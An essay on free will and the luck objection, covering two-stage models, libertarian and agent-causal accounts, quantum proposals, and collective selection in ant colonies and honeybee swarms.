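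The antibody example isn't enough to support Noble and Noble's conclusion. A program that generates random candidates and keeps the best one also has a source of variation and a comparator. If it isn't an agent, agency must require something more than this two-stage structure. Noble and Noble suggest that the difference is partly that people put the random process into the program, whereas organisms developed their own. But an individual organism inherits its immune system from ancestors shaped by natural selection, so they still have to explain why a mechanism with this origin permits agency and one designed by people does not. They also require chance to operate at many levels, which would exclude present programs, but they don't show why an agent needs all those levels.

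### Is "agency" doing any work?

Some biologists object to calling these processes agency even in organisms. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025, volume 38, issue 2), DiFrisco and Gawne assess recent claims that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They call the idea theoretically unsound and find no evidence that it could advance experimental research.

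One of its examples is the lac operon, a set of genes in *E. coli*. When lactose is available and glucose is scarce, two regulatory proteins cause the bacterium to switch on the genes it needs to digest lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe this as a system with several stable states whose chemistry moves it between them, rather than as a bacterium deciding to change its diet, because their description leads to models that researchers can test. They also point out that a heated layer of fluid can switch between patterns of flow. The fluid would be an agent too if switching between stable states were enough for agency.

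Their argument about whole organisms is a more direct problem for the Nobles. To test whether something causes an effect, an experimenter changes it and sees what happens. Nobody can change an organism as a whole without changing its parts, so no experiment can show that the whole organism, rather than some part or property of it, controls a process. Researchers can block the enzyme that mutates antibody genes and observe the result, but it isn't clear what further experiment would show that "the organism" was harnessing those mutations.

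Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target, though he agrees that claims as bold as those they describe would need strong proof. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a limited use of goals in biology. An explanation that mentions goals can be shorter than one that gives every step, and it can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but it may leave things out. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) raises a similar worry, that talk of agency could distract biologists from finding mechanisms.

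The two-stage model can survive this criticism, since it doesn't require agency to be beyond mechanistic explanation. The antibody mechanism works as described whether or not anyone calls the immune system an agent. DiFrisco and Gawne also accept that people have goals in the psychological sense and can act on them. But their paper weakens the inference from antibodies to choice, because we can fully explain how the body finds an antibody without mentioning choice.

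### Who is doing the choosing?

Edwards accepts that brains probably generate and select in a way similar to the immune system. One brain cell sends its signals to about 10,000 others, many of which have the same genetic instructions. These cells would be of little use if they all responded identically, so he suggests that partly random growth gives them slightly different connections. When a signal arrives, the cell whose connections match it best is likely to fire first and suppress the others. If so, the brain needs no separate part to compare the cells and select one.

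This leads him to ask who is choosing. Each cell can only fire or not fire, or perhaps fire faster or slower, so no single cell can answer a question such as "which of these four things should I do?" The most it could do is endorse one of them. Edwards expects small selections to happen in a great many places in a brain, with no central agent controlling them all. The random events that supply the options probably happen in other cells, which may have nothing to do with conscious experience.

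Edwards imagines isolating a part of the brain that selects from options supplied by other parts. This part might not be fully responsible for its selection, because it had no influence over those options. If it also followed general physical laws when selecting, it might not be responsible for how it selected either. Edwards concludes that free will worth having is "a matter of teamwork". Responsibility belongs to the whole person, including the random variation in her brain, because no smaller part does everything that choosing requires.

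This seems right as an argument against looking for a chooser in one place, but it leaves open which processes inside a person count as her choices. Alice's immune system also generates random options and selects among them, yet nobody would say that she chose her antibodies. If her decision to tell the truth is her choice, it must be because of how the selection works, not just because it happens inside her. A plausible difference is that her decision depends on her reasons, such as her belief that her friend would rather know, while how much a B cell multiplies depends on how well a protein binds.

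The same difference helps answer the worry that the comparator is itself a second chooser. If Alice chooses by using a part that compares options, and that part must itself choose, then it seems to need a further part to choose for it, and so on without end. The antibody example shows that this need not happen. Binding compares antibodies in the relevant sense, because those that fit better lead to more cells. No part of this process deliberates, and each step is simpler than the task the steps accomplish together.

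The suspicion is harder to dismiss when the standard of comparison is in question. If Alice has a settled view that honesty matters more than sparing her friend's feelings, a comparator can apply it without any further choice. But if she is still deciding how much honesty matters, she could generate several answers and select among them, and she would need a standard for that too. Eventually she will have to rely on a standard she did not select this way.

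According to Doyle, simple animals inherit such standards. Other animals learn from experience or imagine the consequences of what they might do, and people can also reflect on the values of their culture. These sources remove the need to suppose there is a tiny chooser inside the comparator. They also mean that when Alice applies her standards, she relies on what her genes, upbringing and earlier life have given her, just as a person in a deterministic world would.

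### Does early chance give an agent more control?

Dennett gave six reasons, which Doyle quotes at length, for placing chance before the decision. One is that intelligence can still make the difference, because the person weighs and rejects the considerations that occur to her. Another is that this is the right place for indeterminism "if there is a right place at all". Dennett also thought the arrangement was efficient as biological engineering, that it let moral education influence people without settling everything they do, and that it explained why people feel they author their moral decisions. His final reason was that many smaller decisions surround a major one, such as the decision to stop deliberating and act.

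Chance looks much less attractive when it intervenes after deliberation than when it only supplies thoughts. Alice can reject bad thoughts, but chance that intervenes after she has weighed everything can make her act against her own conclusion. In 1934 the philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, compared an undetermined act of will to a person's legs suddenly carrying him off where he did not want to go.

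The philosopher Alfred Mele described a similar model in 1995. According to Doyle, Mele wanted an account of autonomy that would be defensible whether or not determinism is true, so he confined the indeterminism to an early stage and left the later stage as determined as any compatibilist would want. This makes sense if people don't control what occurs to them anyway. Even in a deterministic world, Alice wouldn't choose which thoughts come to mind, because she would have to think of them first. A little chance at that stage therefore takes away no control she would otherwise have had.

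It is less clear that early chance adds any control. In an invented case, Alice will tell the truth if it occurs to her that her friend would rather know, and will lie if it doesn't. The thought has a 0.3 chance of occurring while she reflects. If we replay her reflection from the beginning many times, she will tell the truth in about 30 per cent of the replays. Van Inwagen could compare her to a biased coin, just as he would if chance affected the decision directly. If we start the replays after the thought has occurred, she will tell the truth every time.

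Moving the chance does improve the explanation of what she did. The replays now differ before she decides, because in some she has thought of her friend's wishes and in others she hasn't. Luck determines only whether the thought occurs to her, and that difference explains why she told the truth rather than lied. This is the kind of contrastive explanation that Ekstrom thought people missed in replay cases.

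She can also reduce this luck by continuing to reflect. If each further round of reflection has the same independent chance *q* of producing the thought, the probability that it occurs at least once in *n* rounds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.3, the probability is 0.83 after five rounds and 0.97 after ten. If a moral education raised *q* to 0.6, the probability would be 0.84 after only two rounds. This is one way to understand Dennett's remarks about education and the decision to stop deliberating. Real thoughts are unlikely to be independent, since a person can keep returning to the same ones, but the calculation shows how someone can have considerable control over a result without controlling any of the random events that contribute to it.

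A deterministic agent could have the same control. Dennett let his consideration-generator use pseudo-random numbers because, according to Doyle, he couldn't see how a quantum event would occur in the brain at just the right time. If a copy of Alice got her thoughts from such a generator, with the same variety and odds, and weighed them as Alice does, the copy would benefit just as much from reflection and education. She would therefore have as much control as Alice.

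Edwards runs into the same difficulty with June and Jill, identical twins whose lives have been exactly alike until June does something admirable and Jill doesn't. He thinks that random variation inside June's brain could make the credit hers, since nothing outside her accounts for the difference. But a pseudo-random process with a seed from elsewhere could produce indistinguishable behaviour. He finds this puzzling and takes comfort in the likelihood that real brains contain true randomness. True randomness would explain where the difference between the twins began, but it would not show that June had any more say in it. If the twins differ only because of a random event, it is hard to see why she should get the credit.

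Doyle thinks true randomness matters because it breaks the chain of causes leading back to before a person was born. The future then depends partly on events that had not yet happened when she began to deliberate. Alice differs from her deterministic copy in this respect, which will matter to people who think nobody is free if the distant past determines everything. But the randomness gives her no more influence over which thoughts occur to her. Doyle reports that Mele himself later compared the early chance to a tiny roulette wheel in the head. Even if the ball is very likely to land in the segment for one action, it is still luck that it didn't land in another.

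The model's supporters also cannot keep chance out of the selection stage entirely. Averaging removes the effect of noise when one option is clearly better supported, but when two are almost level, a very small disturbance can determine which is selected. Edwards accepts this and thinks it harmless, because choices can be more random when they don't matter, as when someone takes a truffle rather than a peppermint from a box of chocolates. However, options can also be evenly balanced when both matter a great deal, as for Ullmann-Margalit's rescuer.

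The philosopher Robert Kane developed a two-stage model but decided that it did not go far enough. In a message that Information Philosopher reproduces, he argues that the agent doesn't control the chance part, and that its result, together with other factors, then determines her will. At the time of choice, she therefore controls none of the factors that determine what she does. Even if some of them arose by chance earlier, only one choice is possible once they are in place.

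Doyle replies that a decision takes time, and that people can generate new options until the last moment. In one of Kane's own examples, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted and is torn between stopping to help and going on. Doyle suggests that she might think of calling for help on her phone as she walks, or of sending passers-by to the victim. This doesn't answer Kane, because the model still allows only one outcome after the last new option has occurred to her. Kane wants at least some decisions to remain open at that point, so that the person deciding can settle them either way for their own reasons.

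## The view that the agent settles the outcome at the open moment

Kane and several other libertarians think that the decision itself must be open. On their accounts, Alice can finish weighing her reasons and still be able either to lie or to tell the truth. She then settles the matter by deciding. Because nothing before the decision settled it, the luck objection is especially pressing for these accounts.

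Libertarians disagree about what settles the outcome. On event-causal accounts, events and states in the agent, such as her reasons and efforts, cause the decision without determining it. On agent-causal accounts, the agent herself causes it, and her contribution can't be fully described by listing events inside her.

### Kane's two efforts

Kane's businesswoman has moral reasons to help the victim of the assault and prudential reasons to hurry to her meeting. According to Kane, she tries to make both choices at once. Each effort is a process in her brain, and the two interfere with each other. The interference magnifies tiny undetermined events in individual neurons, so nothing fixes in advance which effort will succeed. Whether she stops to help or walks on to her meeting, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. Kane calls such decisions "self-forming" because they shape the character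 from which she later acts.

Kane compares the businesswoman to an assassin who might have missed but is still responsible for the killing if the shot hits. He regards the indeterminism in her brain as an obstacle that her effort overcomes if it succeeds.

But the assassin makes only one effort. A closer comparison is an owner who enters two horses in a race that one of them is certain to win. She wants each horse to win, and the winner will be hers either way, but she doesn't settle which horse it is. Kane can reply that the businesswoman is acting when she makes her efforts, whereas the owner only watches. He claims that the businesswoman has "plural voluntary control", meaning that she can make either choice on purpose, for her own reasons and without compulsion. This is a good reason to regard either choice as hers, but it doesn't show how she settles which one she makes.

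Moore applies the objection to the brain. Kane admits that the woman can't control whether particular neurons fire, but he thinks she needs to control only the larger processes that make up her efforts. Moore answers that she can't control those either. He compares her to an empty car rolling downhill, with misaligned wheels pushing it towards a street light and the wind pushing it away. The car may hit the light, but it has no control over whether it does.

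Moore's standard seems too demanding if it requires people to locate and direct their own brain processes. Nobody raises an arm that way, and by that standard people would have no control in a deterministic world either. He also directs his objection at a reading of Kane on which an effort simply is a brain process, and he finds another reading more promising. The horse-owner problem doesn't depend on either reading.

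### Balaguer's torn decisions

The philosopher Mark Balaguer does not rely on the double effort. He focuses on torn decisions, in which a person thinks that two or more options are roughly tied for best and decides while still feeling torn. In Moore's example, Pablo is torn between going to a bar and staying at home, and decides to stay. Balaguer thinks the decision is a product of Pablo's free will if Pablo himself made it and earlier events did not predetermine it. He leaves it to science to find out whether any human decisions are undetermined in the right way.

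Balaguer accepts that quantum events in Pablo's brain may settle which option he takes. He argues that the choice is still Pablo's, because the decision "just was the relevant bunch of quantum events", so if those events settled the matter, Pablo's decision settled it.

Moore replies that this gives Pablo only passive control, the kind a floating leaf has over whether it hits a rock. The leaf causes the collision but can't change course. Moore also doubts that the event has its effects because it is a decision. A long, satisfying jog makes someone sweat because it is long, not because it is satisfying. Similarly, the event in Pablo's brain might keep him at home because of its physical properties, and the fact that it is a decision might make no difference. This problem affects anyone who identifies mental events with brain events, including many compatibilists, so it isn't a reason to reject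 undetermined decisions in particular.

Torn decisions also look very much like picking. Pablo's reasons rule out everything except the bar and his home, but they don't favour either one. Balaguer can say that this is why the final step belongs to Pablo, since only his deciding is left to settle it. However, a shopper who takes one of two identical tins is in much the same position if her movement is undetermined. Pablo feels torn and she probably doesn't, but it is hard to see how feeling torn gives him more control.

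### The agent as a cause

In *Persons and Causes* (2000), Timothy O'Connor argues that a person has a causal power that her parts lack. This power emerges from the organisation of her body and brain, but it is not just the combined activity of those parts. On his view, when Alice decides to tell the truth, she causes her intention to do so, and nothing causes her to cause it. Her reasons can incline her towards one option, but she settles the outcome.

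Helen Steward extends a similar idea to many animals in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). She thinks to act is to settle something about what one's body will do. If determinism were true, the distant past would already have settled everything our bodies do, so there would be no actions, free or unfree. On her account, a dog that sets off across a field exercises a two-way power, because it could have refrained.

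Steward's emphasis on refraining helps with one version of the luck objection. If Alice has overwhelming reasons to tell the truth, it would be strange to require that she might lie for no good reason. Steward requires only that Alice could have refrained from deciding as and when she did, perhaps by thinking a little longer. Waiting is a more reasonable alternative than lying, but a critic can still ask what settled whether she went ahead or waited.

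### Potter and Mitchell on living things

Many philosophers find agent causation mysterious because it seems to add a new kind of cause to the ones that science describes. In the doctoral thesis *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) tries to explain it in terms of how living things are organised. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell supervised the thesis, which is partly based on papers he and Potter wrote together.

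Potter and Mitchell think the future of a brain is always somewhat open. Its present state and the low-level laws of physics allow a range of futures, and the range widens the further ahead one looks. On their view, an undetermined decision need not be caused by any particular random event. They therefore reject the common picture in which a stray quantum event disrupts an otherwise deterministic brain.

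Because low-level physics leaves more than one outcome possible, a system's organisation can narrow the possibilities further. A computer's hardware and software constrain where electrons flow, although the electrons always obey the laws of physics. Living things must maintain their own organisation or they fall apart, and natural selection has favoured those that direct their behaviour in ways that help them survive and reproduce. On this account, Alice as a whole settles her decision by using her motives and reasoning to constrain the noisy processes inside her.

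Potter draws on models of how brains make decisions. In these models, noisy evidence builds up for several options at once, the options inhibit one another, and the process ends when the evidence for one reaches a threshold, which can change with urgency. Potter also argues that people assign weights to their reasons while deliberating, rather than discovering weights that were already there. Alice might begin without a settled view of how much honesty matters here and have one by the time she decides. Her decision then has an explanation that did not exist when she started.

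This is also Potter's answer to the replay argument. Like Buchak, he denies that Alice's decision has an objective probability before she deliberates, but for a different reason. He argues that such a probability would require her brain to encode in advance how strongly she would favour every possible action in every situation, and there are far too many combinations.

That argument seems to rest on a confusion between having a probability and storing one. A radioactive atom has a definite chance of decaying in the next hour, but it doesn't contain a list of possible futures. The replays could also begin much later, after Alice has assigned most of her weights. If the weighting was undetermined, luck may be spread throughout her deliberation rather than concentrated at the end.

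Potter and Mitchell have a good reply to the view that an undetermined decision must be caused by a stray particle. However, their computer example shows that a system's organisation can direct small-scale events without leaving the overall result open, because engineers design computers to suppress noise. This supports the claim in *The Disutility of Indeterminism* that organisms get their control from their organisation and not from the openness of the outcome.

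### Is there anything more to explain?

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, argues that the agent disappears from event-causal accounts when she is needed to settle a decision. If the businesswoman's moral and prudential motives are equally strong, each decision may be equally probable. On an event-causal account, only events, such as her having these motives, can influence her decision, and these events leave both decisions open. Pereboom concludes that nothing about her settles which one she makes.

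Potter, following Mele, replies that "settles" is ambiguous. If it means "guarantees", Pereboom has assumed that control requires determinism. If it means "explains", the weights an agent has assigned to her reasons can settle her decision without guaranteeing it. Balaguer can't easily use this answer, because he thinks the options may still be tied when the person decides.

Shabo (2018), in *The Two-Stage Luck Objection*, tries to state the problem without relying on a disputed notion of control. He calls an outcome "truly random" if it meets four conditions:

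1. Just before it occurs, the state of the world and the laws of nature also allow an alternative.
2. Each possible outcome has an objective probability between 0 and 1.
3. Neither outcome would be anomalous or exceedingly unlikely.
4. Nothing explains which outcome occurs beyond the probabilities and whatever accounts for them.

Like Clara, a woman named Christine can place a bet by starting a randomising machine, but doing so would seriously breach her duty to people who have trusted her with their interests. Her motives give her a 0.55 probability of betting and a 0.45 probability of declining, and she bets. These probabilities already reflect all her motives, so her motives can't also explain why she bets rather than declines. Shabo's argument, like Schlosser's, doesn't require the probabilities to be exact.

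Shabo then argues that people are morally responsible for a choice only if we can reasonably expect them to guide it by the moral standards that apply to them. We can expect Christine not to start the machine, but once she has started it, we can't expect her to make it go into one state rather than the other. He thinks that if her own choice is truly random, we can't expect her to guide that either.

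A libertarian can answer that Christine's sense of duty did guide her, because without it she would have been even more likely to bet. Standards can influence people without guaranteeing that they comply. Shabo includes that influence in the probabilities and asks about what it leaves open. They therefore disagree about whether partial guidance is enough for responsibility.

Agent-causal libertarians can also reply that there is a further explanation, namely that Christine caused her choice. Shabo acknowledges this reply but doesn't pursue it. But if Christine had declined, she would have caused that choice too. Her causal power may explain why the choice was hers, but it doesn't seem to explain why she chose one way rather than the other.

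### Pereboom's wild coincidences

Agent causation also has to fit with physics. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Pereboom asks us to suppose that the physical facts give a certain kind of choice a probability of 0.32. In 1,000 independent choices of this kind, we should expect 320 people to take the option. The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 14.8

so the total should fall between about 291 and 349 roughly 95 per cent of the time. If agents are an additional cause, free to act whatever the physical probabilities are, it is hard to see why their choices would comply. They might take the option half the time, for example, and 500 is more than 12 standard deviations above the expected total. Pereboom thinks that it would be a wild coincidence if free choices kept matching the physical probabilities.

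A probability of 0.32 doesn't prevent anyone from taking either option on a particular occasion, but that doesn't explain why the totals would match. An agent-causal libertarian could predict that they won't match, which would mean the usual physical probabilities are wrong for human brains. Pereboom points out that we have no evidence of this.

A better reply is that the physical probabilities already reflect people's reasons, so the match is not a coincidence. O'Connor allows reasons to shape how likely an agent is to use her power in a given way. If Alice's brain states embody her reasons, those reasons could be the source of both the physical probability of her decision and the probability that she will use her power to make it. However, a world without agent causation could produce exactly the same totals. Defenders can say that the power explains who makes a choice and not how often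 people make it, but then no count of choices could be evidence that the power exists.

Buchak and Potter can instead deny that there is any probability for free choices to match, though they would have to explain why physics doesn't give one for the brain events involved. Kane and Balaguer avoid the coincidence most easily because they take choices to be physical events or the results of physical processes, so choices naturally follow physical probabilities. They can say this because they don't add the agent as a further cause, but Pereboom thinks the agent disappears from their accounts for the same reason.

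### Accepting some randomness

In *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) thinks luck can't be eliminated from undetermined decisions. He sets aside luck in carrying out a decision because it doesn't make anyone's will less free. The harder problem is luck in forming the decision, as when someone who has concluded that murder is wrong still decides to shoot. Carstensen doubts that agent causation helps, because giving the agent a special power doesn't explain how she controls which way she uses it. He concludes that if decisions are undetermined, we must either give up free will or accept some randomness as part of it.

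He accepts the randomness but argues that people can change their own odds. His example is Sven, who wants to eat meat but has judged it better not to contribute to animal suffering. On some days he eats meat anyway. If Sven has free will, he can make what Carstensen calls a recursive decision, one that changes the strength of his own motives. It might weaken his desire for meat or make him more likely to resist it. If such a decision reduced his probability of eating meat at each meal from 0.3 to 0.01, we would expect 10 lapses in 1,000 meals instead of 300.

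The probability could be arbitrarily small without being zero. Carstensen imagines reducing it until Sven has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of eating meat even once in his life. At three meals a day for 60 years, or 65,700 meals, that would require a probability below about 1 in 66 million per meal.

On this account, a person is freer the more of her desires she can change in this way and the more strongly she can change them. She needs this capacity to be free, but she doesn't have to use it. Someone with an addiction may lack it for the desire to take a drug but still have it for other desires.

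Recursive decisions are undetermined, so luck also affects whether Sven makes one. Carstensen accepts that this regress is unavoidable. He also notes that a compatibilist could appeal to the same capacity, since a deterministic agent could change her own motives too. His proposal is a plausible account of how people can have control despite chance. It gives less support to the idea that the openness of the moment gives them control, because Sven's control consists in making some outcomes much less likely beforehand.

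### Quantum accounts of choice

Some physicists have looked for the agent's contribution in quantum mechanics. Henry Stapp starts from John von Neumann's formulation of the theory, in which a system's quantum state changes deterministically between measurements. A measurement then produces one of several possible results, with probabilities that the theory supplies. The theory doesn't specify which measurement somebody will make. Stapp proposes that a person's conscious effort selects which measurement is made on her own brain, and that nature then determines the result.

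In Stapp's account, then, the mind selects outcomes indirectly. If a person repeats the same question quickly enough, she can hold her brain in a state that leads to a particular action. Physicists call this slowing of change through repeated measurement the quantum Zeno effect. In an idealised case, a system left alone for a certain time would change completely from one state to another. If someone measures it *n* times at equal intervals, the probability of finding it in its original state every time is

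P = [cos²(π/2n)]ⁿ

This probability is 0.25 for two measurements, 0.78 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. Every answer follows the usual quantum probabilities, so Stapp can avoid Pereboom's coincidences.

It is very doubtful that brains can do this. The effect depends on delicate quantum states, which are disrupted by contact with their surroundings, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states in neurons would last no longer than about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, far less than the time a neuron takes to fire. Stapp maintains that the effect can survive decoherence. Even if he is right, we can ask what determines which question the person puts to her brain. If her reasons do, her control doesn't come from the indeterminism, and if nothing does, the luck objection applies to the question instead of the answer.

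#### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published what they called the free will theorem in 2006 and a stronger version in 2009. It concerns a kind of particle whose squared spin, measured along any direction, is either 0 or 1. They make three assumptions:

- **Spin:** measurements along three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0, in some order.
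- **Twins:** physicists can prepare two such particles so that measurements along the same direction give the same result, however far apart the particles are.
- **Independence:** two distant experimenters can each choose directions freely, and neither one's choice affects the other's result.

Here "freely" means only that the past does not determine the choice. Conway and Kochen prove that if the experimenters' choices are free in this sense, the particles' responses are too.

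To see why, suppose that the past did determine the responses. A particle's result along one direction could not depend on what the distant experimenter chose to measure. Because the twins always agree, it also could not depend on which other directions were measured with it. Each particle would therefore need a predetermined answer, 0 or 1, for every direction. But Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that no such set of answers is possible. There are sets of directions, one with only 33 members, for which no assignment of 0s and 1s gives every perpendicular triple exactly one 0.

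The theorem assumes that experimenters' choices are undetermined, so it doesn't prove that people have free will. A determinist can reject this assumption, and some hidden-variable theories violate the independence assumption by allowing distant events to influence one another. If the assumptions are true, the theorem shows that determinism fails for particles as well as people. But a response can be undetermined without being controlled, so it doesn't follow that the particle chose it.

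#### Could an agent be purely quantum?

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that quantum processes alone can't even provide the deliberation that agency requires. By a purely quantum system they mean one without decoherence or the collapse that is supposed to accompany measurement. They think an agent must be able to model its surroundings, use the model to compare possible actions, and reliably perform the best one. A person deciding whether to walk or take the bus, for example, imagines both journeys and compares them. Their argument runs as follows:

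1. To model its surroundings, an agent must copy information from them.
2. To compare actions, it must copy the model, so that it can try each action on a separate copy.
3. No quantum process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.
4. Even an agent supplied with perfect copies could not reliably select and perform the best action by purely quantum means.
5. So a purely quantum system cannot be an agent.

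The third step is the no-cloning theorem, which follows from the linearity of quantum mechanics: what a process does to a combination of states is the same combination of what it does to each. Consider a quantum bit with two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. A machine that copies both of these turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. If it receives the combined state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, linearity means that it must produce

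α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

whereas two true copies would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These are the same only if α or β is 0. With equal amounts of |0⟩ and |1⟩, measuring two true copies would give different results half the time, but measuring the machine's output would always give matching results.

Imperfect copying is possible, but the copies get worse as their number grows. Their quality is standardly measured by fidelity, the probability that a copy would pass a test for being the original. The best possible fidelity for M equally good copies of one original is (2M + 1)/(3M). This is 0.83 for two copies and 0.70 for ten, and it approaches 0.67 as M grows. A state chosen at random has an average fidelity of 0.5. An agent that considered more actions would therefore have to use poorer models.

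To show why perfect copies aren't enough, Adlam and colleagues describe a simple agent whose goal is to put a quantum bit into the state |0⟩. It can leave the bit alone or flip it, and it tries both actions on spare copies before acting. The agent always succeeds if the bit is in one of the two basic states. If the bit is in a combined state that a measurement would find to be |0⟩ three times in four, the agent should leave it alone, which would give a fidelity of 0.75. Linearity instead makes the agent perform a mixture of the two actions, with a fidelity of only about 0.625, so deliberating gives a worse result here than doing nothing.

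The difficulty disappears if the agent knows in advance which set of basic states its surroundings will be in. Decoherence makes this possible for everyday objects by driving them into a stable set of states that other systems can copy. Adlam and colleagues therefore conclude that agency requires classical resources, even in a fundamentally quantum world.

Their proof doesn't apply directly to Kane, whose businesswoman has an ordinary brain that can store and copy information, but they challenge him to say where the quantum randomness enters. If it enters only after she has finished deliberating, it just selects between two intentions she has already formed. Kane thinks it affects her efforts throughout. But if those efforts put her brain into a superposition of two intentions, it isn't clear how she could stop to consider a third option, such as phoning for help. Kane could reply that no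 such superposition is needed, because undetermined events in her neurons could leave her brain in a definite state at each moment, able to form new plans, while nothing fixes which effort will win.

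## The view that selection needs no chooser

Kane, O'Connor and their critics start with a person who decides and ask what she contributes, while other writers start with cases in which one outcome prevails although nobody seems to have decided anything. Ant colonies settle on a path, bee swarms on a home, and species change as some variants outbreed others. If these are real cases of selection, we can't infer from selection alone that somebody chose.

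### Two equal branches

In 1990 the Brussels researcher Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues described how Argentine ants cross a bridge with two equally long branches. At first the ants used both branches in similar numbers, but as they laid down pheromone, the chemical that makes up their scent trails, most came to use the same branch.

Deneubourg's explanation was a rule for the next ant's behaviour. If A ants have already taken one branch and B ants the other, the probability that the next ant takes the first branch is

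P = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

The number k represents the attraction of an unmarked branch, so a large k means many ants must pass before the scent matters much. The exponent n represents how sharply ants respond to a difference in scent. Deneubourg used k = 20 and n = 2. The first ant is then equally likely to go either way. If it takes branch A, the second ant follows with a probability of 21² / (21² + 20²), or 0.524. Once 30 ants have taken A and 10 have taken B, the probability is 50² / (50² + 30²), or 0.735.

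At that point, the lead is not yet feeding itself. Branch A has had 75 per cent of the traffic, slightly more than the next ant's 0.735 probability of taking it, so its share will tend to slip. If 400 ants had divided in the same proportion, 300 to 100, the probability would be 0.877 and A's share would tend to grow. We can also work out when a small lead begins to grow. Suppose N ants have crossed and A has d more than half of them. Its share exceeds one half by d/N, while the next ant's probability of taking it exceeds one half by about nd/(2k + N). The second amount is larger when

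N > 2k / (n − 1)

With Deneubourg's values, this means more than 40 ants. A chance lead among the early ants can then grow into a fixed path. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the branches are alike but end up with very unequal traffic.

Le Goff and Soulier (2017), in *Parameter Estimation of a Two-Colored Urn Model Class*, describe the long-run consequences of the rule, assuming that the pheromone doesn't evaporate. If n is greater than 1, then after some point every ant takes the same branch. If n is less than 1, the traffic approaches an even split. If n is exactly 1, A's share settles at a value that varies between runs.

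Which branch wins seems to be an accident. *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (Manoj and Prasath, 2026) summarises the results of bridge experiments described in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989). With equal branches, the colony strongly preferred one branch in each trial, but a given branch won 12 of the 26 trials, close to the 13 expected by chance.

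The evidence for Deneubourg's exact rule is weaker. Le Goff and Soulier sent ants from a colony of about 200 through a fork one at a time, removing each ant as soon as it had entered a branch. They ran 50 trials of 100 ants each, and one branch seemed to win in fewer than ten trials. Their main estimate of n was 1.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.99, so they couldn't tell whether one branch would eventually have won in the other trials. A hundred ants may also be too few, since one branch has to gain a lead before the scent can amplify it.

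Individual ants may not follow Deneubourg's rule. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, point out that researchers had fitted it to the behaviour of whole colonies. They tracked ants in an open arena and found that an ant's turn was proportional to the difference between the pheromone on its left and right, divided by the total. Simulated ants that turned this way still formed trails. Perna and colleagues also showed mathematically that a proportional response plus some random error in direction can produce the sharper response that Deneubourg's rule describes, so a colony can have a strong preference that none of its ants has.

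Argentine ants lay and follow pheromone in both directions, so traffic on a branch attracts more traffic. The selection of one branch depends on this loop. Manoj and Prasath show that if only returning ants laid pheromone and only outgoing ants followed it, the traffic in their model would always divide evenly between equal branches. Crowding on a narrow bridge can restore the use of both branches. According to *Analytical and Numerical Investigation of Ant Behavior Under Crowded Conditions* (2008), ants that meet head-on at the entrance to a branch push one another back, and a pushed ant takes the other branch about 60 per cent of the time.

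Like the shopper with two identical tins of soup, the colony can benefit from ending up with one branch even though nothing favours that branch over the other. I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants*, explain that concentrating on one of two equally good food sources helps a colony to monopolise it when there are competitors.

### When the better option wins

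If the branches differ in length, the result is no longer arbitrary. In experiments by Goss and colleagues, colonies preferred the shorter branch in 15 of 18 trials when the other was 1.4 times as long, and in all 14 trials when it was twice as long. They explain this preference by the difference in crossing times, so no ant has to measure the branches. An ant needs about 20 seconds to cross the short branch and 40 seconds to cross one twice as long. The first ants to reach the far end have therefore usually taken the short branch, and they begin marking it from that end while the long branch still has fresh scent only at its entrance.

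The same process can keep a colony on the longer route. When the experimenters added the short branch 30 minutes after the start, only 2 of 18 colonies switched to it. The long branch already had so much pheromone that the ants kept taking it.

Colonies of another species, the black garden ant (*Lasius niger*), can select the short branch even when it is added late, because the ants use their own sense of direction as well as the trail. In a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues describe how these ants often turn round in the middle of the long branch, apparently because they notice that they are heading almost at right angles to their goal.

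Honeybee swarms are even better at selecting the best option. When a colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, which hang in a cluster while scouts look for a new home. In 2001, the biologists Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman reported offering swarms five nest boxes at a time, one excellent and four acceptable. The swarm selected the excellent box in four of five trials. If each box had been equally likely to be selected, the probability of the excellent one winning at least four times would have been less than 1 per cent.

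Most bees never see any of the sites. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective*, even most scouts that visit a site visit only one. A scout returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance that indicates where her site is, dancing more strongly for a better site. Other scouts then visit the site and may dance for it too. *The neglected bee trees* adds that each scout stops dancing after a while however good her site is, so sites that attract few new dancers gradually drop out.

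Small differences in recruitment can compound quickly. Suppose that each dancer for the excellent box recruits 1.5 new dancers before she stops, and each dancer for an acceptable box recruits 1.1. After five rounds, each original dancer for the excellent box has about 7.6 successors and each one for the acceptable box has about 1.6, although no bee has compared the two boxes.

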